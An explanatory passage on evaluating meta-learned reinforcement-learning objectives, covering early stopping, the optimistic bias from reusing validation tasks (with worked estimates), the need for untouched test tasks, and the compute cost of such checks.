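Early stopping limits how long the search can adapt to its meta-training tasks. At regular intervals, the researcher freezes the current objective, uses it to train new agents on separate validation tasks, and records their scores. The search ends when those scores stop rising, and the researcher keeps the best version. This method covers whatever changes the validation tasks include, so it can also reveal overfitting to one learner or to short training runs if validation uses a different learner or longer runs.

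The right time to stop searching for a loss function depends on which tasks and agents the researcher uses to test the loss. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, longer searches helped on Hopper but hurt untrained agents on Lunar Lander. Testing with agents already trained by earlier versions of the loss would have missed this problem.

Reusing the same validation tasks to compare objectives gradually makes those tasks part of the search. Suppose 50 versions of an objective are equally good in general, but each one's advantage varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging over four validation tasks reduces the standard deviation to 5. If the versions vary independently, the highest-scoring one will appear about 11 points better than it is. Running more seeds won't correct this, because the versions really do differ on those four tasks.

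If the researcher uses the results to adjust the search and repeats it 20 times, there are 1,000 versions to choose from, and the expected overestimate rises to about 16 points. Successive versions usually resemble one another, so the actual overestimate would be lower. Under the same assumptions, using 25 validation tasks instead of four would reduce the 16-point estimate to about 6.5 points.

An unbiased final score needs a third set of tasks that had no influence on the search or the stopping point. LPG's Atari test fell slightly short of this standard because two of the games had also influenced the choice of rule.

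The checks also take computation and tasks away from the search. Checking 50 versions on ten tasks with five agents per task requires 2,500 training runs, about 12% of the number used to find LPO. Holding back tasks can also make the learned rules worse, since Jackson and colleagues' rules improved as the search used more levels.
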